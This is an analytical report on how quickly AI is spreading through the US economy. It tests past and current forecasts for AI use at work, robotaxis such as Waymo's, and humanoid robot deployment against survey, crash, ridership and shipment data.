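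Estimates of AI use at work vary widely depending on what a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, while only about 18% of firms used AI at the end of the year. Most firms are very small, and when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by their number of employees, the share using AI was 32% rather than 18%. The share of working hours assisted by generative AI is far lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of an estimated range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

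According to the latest official figures, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

A growth rate is hard to work out from these data because the survey question changed. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the difference between figures from before and after the change is therefore due to the new question rather than growth. Under the old question, adoption had risen by 68% in the year to September 2025. Firms' own plans have been a reasonable guide to adoption.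 About 9% said in early 2025 that they would use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June.

These surveys show who has the tool, but not who depends on it. A firm counts as a user even if one employee asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment. For example, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

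Programmers already appear to depend on AI. Their reluctance to work without it kept METR from repeating its trial. This is the best evidence against a lag of decades, but programming is unusually well suited to AI because the work was already digital and programmers could often check the results at once.

The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and diffusion better than they support the timescale the two propose. Narayanan's slides show how a familiar tool can have a small economic effect. If AI assists between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and makes those hours 25% more productive, total productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

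### The case for faster diffusion

AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet took around five years to reach, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The report attributes AI's speed to its usefulness for many kinds of work, the digital equipment people already have, and the ability to use it by typing or speaking.

Sarma and colleagues describe a more ambitious argument, that highly capable AI could overcome the barriers to its own adoption. It might adapt to a company's existing procedures and learn the job as a new employee would. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AGI could do much of the planning for a reorganisation itself. This is the most important difference between AGI and earlier technologies. It would shorten delays caused by a lack of expertise, but not those caused by a regulator's timetable or by managers who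 don't want to change.

Falling costs should help too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. The table applies this to a job that costs $1 billion today, with a slower, twofold fall for comparison:

| Years from now | Cost falls fourfold a year | Cost falls twofold a year |
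|---|---|---|
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | $954 | $977,000 |

At the fourfold rate, work that only a giant company can afford in 2026 would be affordable for most households in rich countries by 2036. At the twofold rate, it would still cost nearly a million dollars. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen faster than either rate, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though competition between suppliers accounts for some of that.

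Genewein and colleagues warn that actual costs may fall more slowly. Newer AI may need much more computing power, and in areas such as cyber-defence an older model may be useless against an attacker using the latest one. Companies may also use much of their computing power for research instead of serving customers.

Price is only one of several barriers to adoption. Basic chatbots have been free since 2022, yet two years later AI assisted only a few per cent of working hours. Cheaper computing will matter most for long, complex jobs done by teams of AI agents, which are still expensive.

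### Why software spreads faster than machines

A company can release new software to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but machines spread more slowly because each one has to be built and usually replaces one that still works. Grübler suggests that cars replaced horses in about 12 years because horses and cars both had working lives of roughly that length. Catalytic converters, which reduce exhaust pollution, also took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet. If every car sold from tomorrow could drive itself, and cars lasted 12 years, about half the cars on the road would still need a driver in six years.

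Whole networks take longer, as canals, railways and roads did. *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) found a consistent relationship between how much an energy technology grows and how long that growth takes. According to slides from the National Academies, a technology spreads faster when it replaces an existing one. Robotaxis should therefore spread faster than roads did, because they use existing roads, but more slowly than chatbots. Robotaxis and general-purpose robots are still rare compared with chatbots, which have a billion users.

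AI software is also less widely used in physical work. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows much lower AI use in farming, transport and construction than in information, finance and professional services.

Software is cheap to copy, but it can still spread slowly when people have to decide together whether to adopt it. Britain introduced postage stamps in 1840, and although they needed little equipment, 37 other countries took nearly 50 years to copy the idea. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks. A person can start using a chatbot tonight, but a city has to agree on a budget, a contract and who is responsible for mistakes before an AI can run its traffic lights. City services could therefore be among the last parts of the everyday-AGI forecast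 to come true.

### What experts expect

The median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts also gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The organisers had told them the current level was 2%, a figure from an early version of a study whose later version supports 4.1%. Some experts might have forecast a higher share if they had been told 4.1%.

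Early growth along an S-curve does little to narrow the forecast for 2039, because the result depends heavily on where the curve levels off. Suppose the AI-assisted share of work hours rises from 4.1% in late 2024 to 18% in late 2030. By the end of 2039, it would reach about 72% if it eventually levels off at 100%, but only 29% if it levels off at 30%. A person is still working during each assisted hour, so even 72% would not show that AI did a tenth of all work by itself, which was the threshold set earlier for work.

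Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups what AI would do to the American economy. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. LEAP's figure for working hours implies a similar effect, since going from 4.1% to 18% of hours, with a 25% productivity gain in each, would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

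The researchers then asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. If that happened, economists expected the following by 2050:

- annual growth of 3.5%
- a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 62% to 55%
- a rise to 80% in the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households

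AI would cause about half the fall in participation, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. The rest reflects other trends, such as an ageing population.

These forecasts are striking because AI in this scenario can already do most jobs, yet most adults are still in the labour force twenty years later. The economists expected growth to stay near its usual rate, citing adoption lags, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. That history is the best available guide, but it includes no machine that could do most human work. The economists' answers varied much more for the rapid scenario than for their main forecast. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of when AGI will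 arrive would settle only the smaller part of the dispute.

### How a 2016 forecast of city life in 2030 is turning out

In 2016 a panel of 17 experts, convened by a long-running study of AI at Stanford University, described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, is a useful test because it was careful and covered many parts of daily life, and 2030 is only four years away.

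The panel wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace". Ten years later, robotaxis carry passengers in several cities, but most residents of a typical city still travel with a human driver. The panel also expected special-purpose robots to deliver packages and clean offices. Such robots exist, but few people would call them a normal part of city life.

It was closer on policing. It predicted that cities would rely heavily on AI for public safety by 2030, using cameras, drones and software that predicts crime. Many police forces now use the cameras and drones. Crime prediction has been less successful, and Santa Cruz, California, banned it in 2020. The panel's expectation that AI would at first replace tasks, not whole jobs, has also held up fairly well.

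The panel's largest miss was failing to foresee general-purpose software. It knew that researchers were working on systems that could hold a conversation, but it described AI as a set of specialised applications, each needing years of separate work. Today one chatbot can tutor a child, translate a lease and write a program. The panel expected transport to be one of the first areas where the public would have to trust AI with something important, but hundreds of millions of people were asking chatbots for advice before they had ever seen a driverless car.

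## Testing forecasts of self-driving vehicles against deployment

Companies and regulators now publish enough about driverless cars to check old forecasts against the record. The result depends on what a forecaster meant by "self-driving", because a car that drives itself only around central Phoenix is very different from one that can drive itself anywhere.

### What the levels of automation mean

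*J3016* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels based on which parts of the driving the system does and whether it can do them everywhere.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
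| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

General Motors' Super Cruise, which drivers must supervise at all times, is Level 2 automation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 cars. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

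A Level 4 car can be limited by area, road type, speed or weather. A company with a Level 5 car could sell it to anyone in the country, but a company running a Level 4 service has to map and test each new area, get permission where the law requires it, and find somewhere to charge and clean the cars. Someone who lives inside the service area but works outside it still needs another way to get to work, so the number of cities served is a poor measure of the share of trips the service covers.

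Level 4 cars can also get help from people. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or suggests a path, for example around unexpected roadworks, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person controls the steering and brakes, which SAE International does not count as automation. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars in California needed remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. If each instance took two minutes of someone's time, one full-time assistant could support about 30,000 rides a week. Remote help is therefore a running cost, but it doesn't require a driver for every car.

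### Two forecasts for 2030, and why they failed

In 2017, Arbib and Seba of the research group RethinkX predicted in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* that fleets of on-demand electric cars would carry 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving driverless vehicles. According to Gardnerweb, they expected the number of vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million to 44 million because a ride would cost a quarter as much as using one's own car.

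The start of the ten-year period is debatable because no regulator ever approved self-driving vehicles nationwide in a single decision. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so 2030 is a fair deadline.

RethinkX's assumption about the car was wrong. Its forecast included Level 5 vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017). With those on sale, adoption would depend mainly on price, so RethinkX expected the change to be "driven by economics". Six years after the Phoenix launch, most Americans cannot order a driverless ride at any price.

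The Boston Consulting Group (BCG)'s *By 2030, 25% of Miles Driven in US Could Be in Shared* (2017) was more cautious, forecasting that shared autonomous electric cars could account for about a quarter of the miles driven in the US by 2030, mainly in large cities. That would be about 900 billion miles a year, according to Gardnerweb's *25% of U.S. Travel Could be in Driverless EVs by 2030*. BCG's forecast depended on a 60% fall in the cost of travel. In Chicago, for instance, the cost would drop from $1.20 a mile to 50 cents.

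That fall in cost has not happened. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ride-hailing with a human driver, so it competes more with Uber than with private cars. Driving without riders is part of the difficulty. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that rate, a car drives 1.92 miles for every mile with a rider, so a fare of 50 cents per rider mile would cover costs only if running the car cost 26 cents or less per mile driven.

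Both forecasts have four years left, but neither can plausibly come true. If Waymo's rides average 4.25 miles everywhere, as they do in California, its half a million rides a week add up to about 110 million miles a year. BCG's forecast is roughly 8,000 times that. To reach it by the end of 2030, Waymo's mileage would have to double about every four months. Its California ridership grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. If its mileage grew at that rate until the end of 2030, it would still be less than a thousandth of BCG's forecast.

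### How far Waymo has got

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune. Most were in California, where it gave about 357,000 a week in September, a record. Rides there fell over the summer, and September's figure was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% higher than in April.

The fleet is just as concentrated. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates for September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but about 100 in Dallas and only dozens in Denver. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, probably close to its whole fleet at the time. On those figures, each car gives about 18 rides a day.

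Expansion has become much quicker. Waymo took four years to go from its first public service, in Phoenix, to a limited service in Austin, its fourth city. By November 2026 it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), although CNN counted 13. But service within a new city can grow slowly. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, it gradually admitted riders from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Approval also comes before service. In August California approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18, and the public data don't show how many rides people have taken in the new counties.

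### Whether the cars are safer than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It then raises the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. For both human drivers and its own cars, it counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

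The last adjustment accounts for little of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and those also fell by 82%.

Empty cars matter more, because they have no occupants who could be hurt and they transport no one. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles were empty, as they were in California last quarter, it would have had about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, still about two-thirds below the human rate. Counting only miles with a rider is a harsher test than Waymo's own, and more relevant to someone choosing between a robotaxi and driving.

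The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The software can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, it found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower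 streets make crashes less severe, so some of the difference may come from where the cars drive.

Together these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the cars' advantage over an alert driver must be smaller. Waymo's data come from cities with little snow, and they cannot yet show whether the cars prevent deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might be expected to have about three over this distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

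### The freeway ban

The safety comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had some of its worst trouble in 2026. Google's engineers had aimed at freeway driving since 2009, and Waymo began offering it to the public in November 2025. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

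In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides because its cars kept entering closed construction zones. It recalled the fleet in June to change the software and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

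Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. To get California's ban lifted, it has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). By the end of November it had also issued two more safety recalls, one of them before it had a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

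City rides continue, and the previous pause suggests the loss of ridership will be limited. In July and August, when freeway rides were mostly unavailable, Waymo's California rides averaged about 13% below their April level. Airport rides will fall most. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called them "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

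Waymo's first repair didn't work, which has more serious implications for forecasts. Because every car runs similar software, thousands might repeat a mistake that one makes at a construction zone. A successful repair can also reach the whole fleet at once for the same reason, but until Waymo finds one, a regulator has good reason to stop every car.

### Tesla, China and trucks

Tesla now has 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, and Waymo has 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying passengers. In June, city officials counted about 50 Teslas and more than 250 Waymos operating in Austin, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

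Mileage is a better guide. Tesla announced in September that its robotaxis had driven a million miles without a safety monitor, up from 380,000 in late July, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The total grew rapidly, but from a very low base. A million miles is also too few to judge safety, since human drivers would have only about four injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo uses. In the San Francisco area, Tesla's cars still carried a safety monitor.

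Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs the largest service outside the United States that publishes regular figures. Baidu (2026) announced in July that its Apollo Go cars had completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. That is about 246,000 a week, but Baidu and Uber had already reported more than 250,000 a week the previous autumn, so most of the growth happened in 2025. In November Baidu (2026) reported that the service had reached 30 cities and driven 34 million kilometres (about 21 million miles) during the third quarter, but didn't say how many rides it had completed. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone. Two other Chinese operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had roughly a thousand robotaxis at the start of 2026.

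Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, so construction zones matter at least as much for them as for Waymo.

Self-driving vehicles are getting cheaper. Baidu priced its latest robotaxi at about $28,000 in 2024. Tesla has begun offering its two-seat Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Over nine years, the subscription would cost more than the car. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner can't take it anywhere its software won't drive.

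Waymo doesn't publish what its cars cost, but we can estimate how much the price matters. A robotaxi that gives 18 rides a day for five years gives about 33,000 rides, so a $30,000 vehicle would add about 90 cents to the cost of each ride, and a $150,000 vehicle about $4.50. A cheap car therefore makes a big difference on short trips, but the operator still has to pay for charging, cleaning, insurance, remote assistants and empty miles.

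### How many doublings to a tenth of all trips

The threshold set earlier for "ordinary" travel was 10% of passenger trips in vehicles with no human driver. The latest National Household Travel Survey, from 2022, found that Americans made an average of about 2.3 trips a day by all means of transport. For the roughly 310 million Americans aged five and over, that is about 5 billion trips a week, so the threshold is about 500 million driverless trips a week.

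Waymo's half a million weekly rides would have to grow a thousandfold to reach that level. Since 2^10 is 1,024, that takes almost exactly ten doublings. The time needed is:

years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

| Annual growth | Years needed | 10% of trips reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 2057 |
| 50% | 17 | 2043 |
| 70% | 13 | End of 2039 |
| 100% | 10 | 2036 |
| 200% | 6.3 | 2033 |

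Driverless rides would have to grow by about 70% a year for 13 years to meet the deadline in the everyday-AGI forecast. At California's growth rate of 50% a year, they would reach the required level four years late. Growth also tends to slow as a technology spreads, so rides would probably need to grow faster than 70% a year at first.

The starting figures matter less than the growth rate. Using the 2017 survey's figure of about 3.4 trips a day would add roughly half a doubling, and counting everyone in the car instead of rides would remove about as much. If other companies already gave as many rides in the US as Waymo, which they don't, one fewer doubling would be needed, a difference of about 21 months at 50% growth.

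Factories are unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 18 rides a day, 500 million rides a week would take about 4 million robotaxis, a quarter of the new vehicles that Americans buy in a typical year. Tesla plans a building near Berlin where it could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Finding enough places where each car can give 18 rides a day is harder. If robotaxis served only the areas where half of American trips take place, they would need to provide 20% of the trips there to reach 500 million rides a week.

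### How long the existing cars would last

People could also reach the threshold by buying self-driving cars. Suppose every new car sold in the United States from tomorrow were self-driving. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so each year's sales would replace about 5.5% of the fleet. How quickly the old cars disappear would depend on which ones people scrap.

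| Share of the fleet that is autonomous | If people always scrap the oldest cars | If people scrap cars of any age equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 16 years | 41 years |

The true figures lie between the two columns, because old cars are more likely to be scrapped but crashes destroy new ones too. Either way, replacing half the fleet would take longer than the six years implied by a 12-year working life, because Americans now keep cars longer. People drive newer cars more, so autonomous cars' share of trips would be somewhat higher than their share of the fleet.

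Autonomous cars could make up 10% of the fleet without every new car being autonomous, which no one expects soon. If a quarter of new cars sold from late 2032 onwards could drive themselves on ordinary trips, they would reach that share by the end of 2039. Companies would have to sell cars that could drive themselves in enough places and conditions for a household to rely on them. The Cybercab is an early attempt at this, in a few Texas cities.

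### What current forecasters assume

Recent forecasts are far more modest than those made in 2017, and most assume driverless cars will stay at Level 4 for a long time.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that about 35,000 robotaxis would supply around 8% of the American ride-hailing market in 2030. It assumed that operators would keep adding cars and entering new cities much as they do now. If each car provided as many rides as Waymo's cars do now, that fleet would provide about 4.5 million rides a week. Reaching that number would require growth of roughly 70% a year from today's level.

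The experts on the LEAP panel were bolder. Their median forecast in 2025 was that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the public's was 12%. Ride-hailing accounts for only about 1% of all trips, so even the experts' figure is about 0.2% of all American trips.

The World Economic Forum and BCG expected in 2025 that about 4% of new private cars sold worldwide in 2035 would have Level 4 features, and that robotaxis would operate at scale in 40 to 80 cities. They assumed that most buyers would settle for cheaper systems that a driver supervises. This was much more cautious than BCG's 2017 forecast that a quarter of miles driven in the United States would be driverless by 2030. S&P Global Mobility said in 2023 that Level 5 cars would not be on sale before 2035. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a long-standing sceptic, expects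 half of new vehicles to be autonomous by about 2045 and half the fleet by about 2060. He assumes that the technology will be expensive at first and spread through new-car sales, as automatic transmissions and airbags did.

Litman's assumption fits private cars better than robotaxis, because a passenger can switch to a robotaxi without replacing a car. It could also be wrong if rapid progress in general AI led to software that could handle unfamiliar roads as well as people do, which would remove much of the work of starting service in each new area. Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests this had not happened by November 2026.

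Ridership in 2030 will provide an early test of the forecast for 2039. If the LEAP experts are right, driverless cars will be giving about 12 million rides a week by the end of 2030, and growth of 50% a year would then be enough to reach a tenth of all trips by the end of 2039. If Goldman Sachs is right, growth would have to stay near 70% a year for those nine years. A count well below 4.5 million rides a week at the end of 2030 would make the travel part of the everyday forecast very unlikely, unless private buyers had by then begun to choose self-driving cars.

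## Testing forecasts of robot workforces against deployment

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, so in one sense robot workforces already exist. The forecast that AGI will be part of daily life requires robots that can switch from one job to another as a person does. Forecasters often support this prediction with figures that combine four very different kinds of machine.

### Four kinds of robot

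Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a job such as welding. About 5 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7% a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029.

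The International Federation of Robotics publishes sales of warehouse and home robots rather than the number in use. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* draws on a sample of 238 suppliers, so true sales are probably higher. Amazon alone had deployed a million robots in its warehouses, the company announced in July 2025. Nobody knows how many home robots are still in use, but at current sales there must be tens of millions. Most are single-purpose machines such as vacuum cleaners.

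| Kind of robot | Latest worldwide figure | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial robots | 5 million in use at the end of 2025 | 9% |
| Warehouse and transport robots | 117,500 sold in 2025 | 21% |
| Home robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | 37% |
| Humanoids | 16,000 shipped in 2025, more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 | About 210% expected for 2026 |

Humanoids matter most for the forecast because their makers intend them to do many jobs in places built for people. Rebuilding a car plant for conventional automation often costs more than the robot, as Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* explains. A robot that can work in the existing plant would avoid that expense.

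### Who buys humanoids

Counts of humanoids for 2025 vary widely. The federation counted about 7,000. The research firm Omdia counted 13,000 (Ngo 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (Bug, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*), and IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN 2026).

Definitions explain part of the difference. The federation's figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for professional use. That leaves out Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling models, which is about 130 centimetres tall. Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, which its rival Agibot sells, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

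The gap is even larger for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 robots worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, while the head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for testing forecasts because they cover both years and show what buyers do with the robots.

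Entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments in that half-year, research and the production of training data for 27%, and guiding visitors for 19%. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to warehouses and logistics. Together, these two industrial uses received about 3,900 humanoids, while factories were installing around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). This may not contradict Counterpoint, whose shares for entertainment, guiding, factories and warehouses also add up to 70%. Smart Analytics Global may be counting entertainment robots as commercial.

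Chinese state-owned enterprises placed many of the 2025 orders, for use in places such as power plants and data centres or for entertainment, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Chinese regulators are examining whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand.

The leading Chinese makers have nonetheless found some regular work for their robots. Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Its wheeled G2 robots load machines and help with assembly for the manufacturers Longcheer and Joyson. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, although a new line of lifelike receptionist and guide robots drove its growth in the third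 quarter. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan. Unitree still sells mostly in small batches, for research and entertainment.

American makers have shipped far fewer. In January 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla would build several thousand Optimus robots and have them doing useful things by the end of the year. Counterpoint put Tesla's share of 2025 installations at just under 5%, or about 800 robots. Weekly production then rose from a few dozen in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla uses most of them for testing and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

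Musk now expects to deliver the first Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). Tesla has not published a price or how many it has built (Infobae, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*, 2026). Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, tested the Atlas robot in October 2025 and plans to put it to work from 2028.

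### How to tell a job from a pilot or a show

The American company Figure's robot, Figure 02, helped build 30,000 BMWs at the carmaker's plant in South Carolina. Caradisiac's *Terminator inspire la fin de Figure 02 après 30 000 BMW X3* reports that the robot worked for 1,250 hours over eleven months and placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding, or about three per car.

Figure's robot at BMW handled about 72 parts an hour, doing the same operation throughout. BMW and Figure have not published how fast a person does the job, so the trial is better evidence of endurance than of productivity. It was also only one pilot at one plant. Carmakers usually test between a few and a few dozen humanoids per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

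| Type of use | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid production job | The customer pays for regular work, has no planned end date and orders more robots | Galbot's pharmacy robots, which have moved from a pilot to daily operation |
| Pilot | A few robots, a fixed period and a task prepared for them | Figure 02 at BMW |
| Demonstration | The maker chooses the task and the setting | Figure 03 sorting parcels on a livestream |
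| Remote operation | A person controls the movements or takes over when the robot gets stuck | Many current humanoids, at least part of the time |

Remote operation is the hardest of these to detect because it can happen in paid work as well as in demonstrations. A video of Figure 03 robots walking out of their factory did not show whether anyone was controlling them, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*. Figure has built about a thousand robots but does not disclose how many work for customers.

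The most useful measure would be the number of times a person has to step in per hour of robot work. Without that figure, a repeat order from the same customer is the best sign that the robots are worth their cost. Renault has set a verifiable target of having ten Calvin humanoids, made by Wandercraft, at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027.

### How robots learn physical work

Many new humanoids use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and produces movements. Developers usually train one in stages:

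1. They start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can recognise a towel.
2. People demonstrate tasks, often by operating the robot remotely. The system records the camera images, the position of each joint and the commands that moved it.
3. The network looks at a recorded moment and predicts the next movements. Training adjusts it to reduce the error, which is often the average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)².
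4. The robot practises, and developers reward its successes or have people correct its mistakes.

Copying works best in situations that the demonstrations covered. If the robot grips a towel slightly off-centre, it may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is then more likely to be wrong. Long chores are affected most, since a robot that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a twenty-step chore only 54% of the time.

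Developers are now adding world models to robots, which predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. A robot could, for instance, predict that a cup will tip over and choose a different grip. Counterpoint expects world models to help robots with long tasks and tasks for which they have few or no examples.

Robot developers are mainly short of training data. A language model can learn from the internet, which has no comparable record of how hard to squeeze a tomato or what a stuck drawer feels like. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would produce about 37 million hours of data in a year.

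This data shortage also inflates sales figures. Companies and laboratories buy humanoids to produce training data, and more than a quarter of shipments in early 2026 went to research and data production. Those sales could fall once developers have enough data, or if investors stop paying to collect it.

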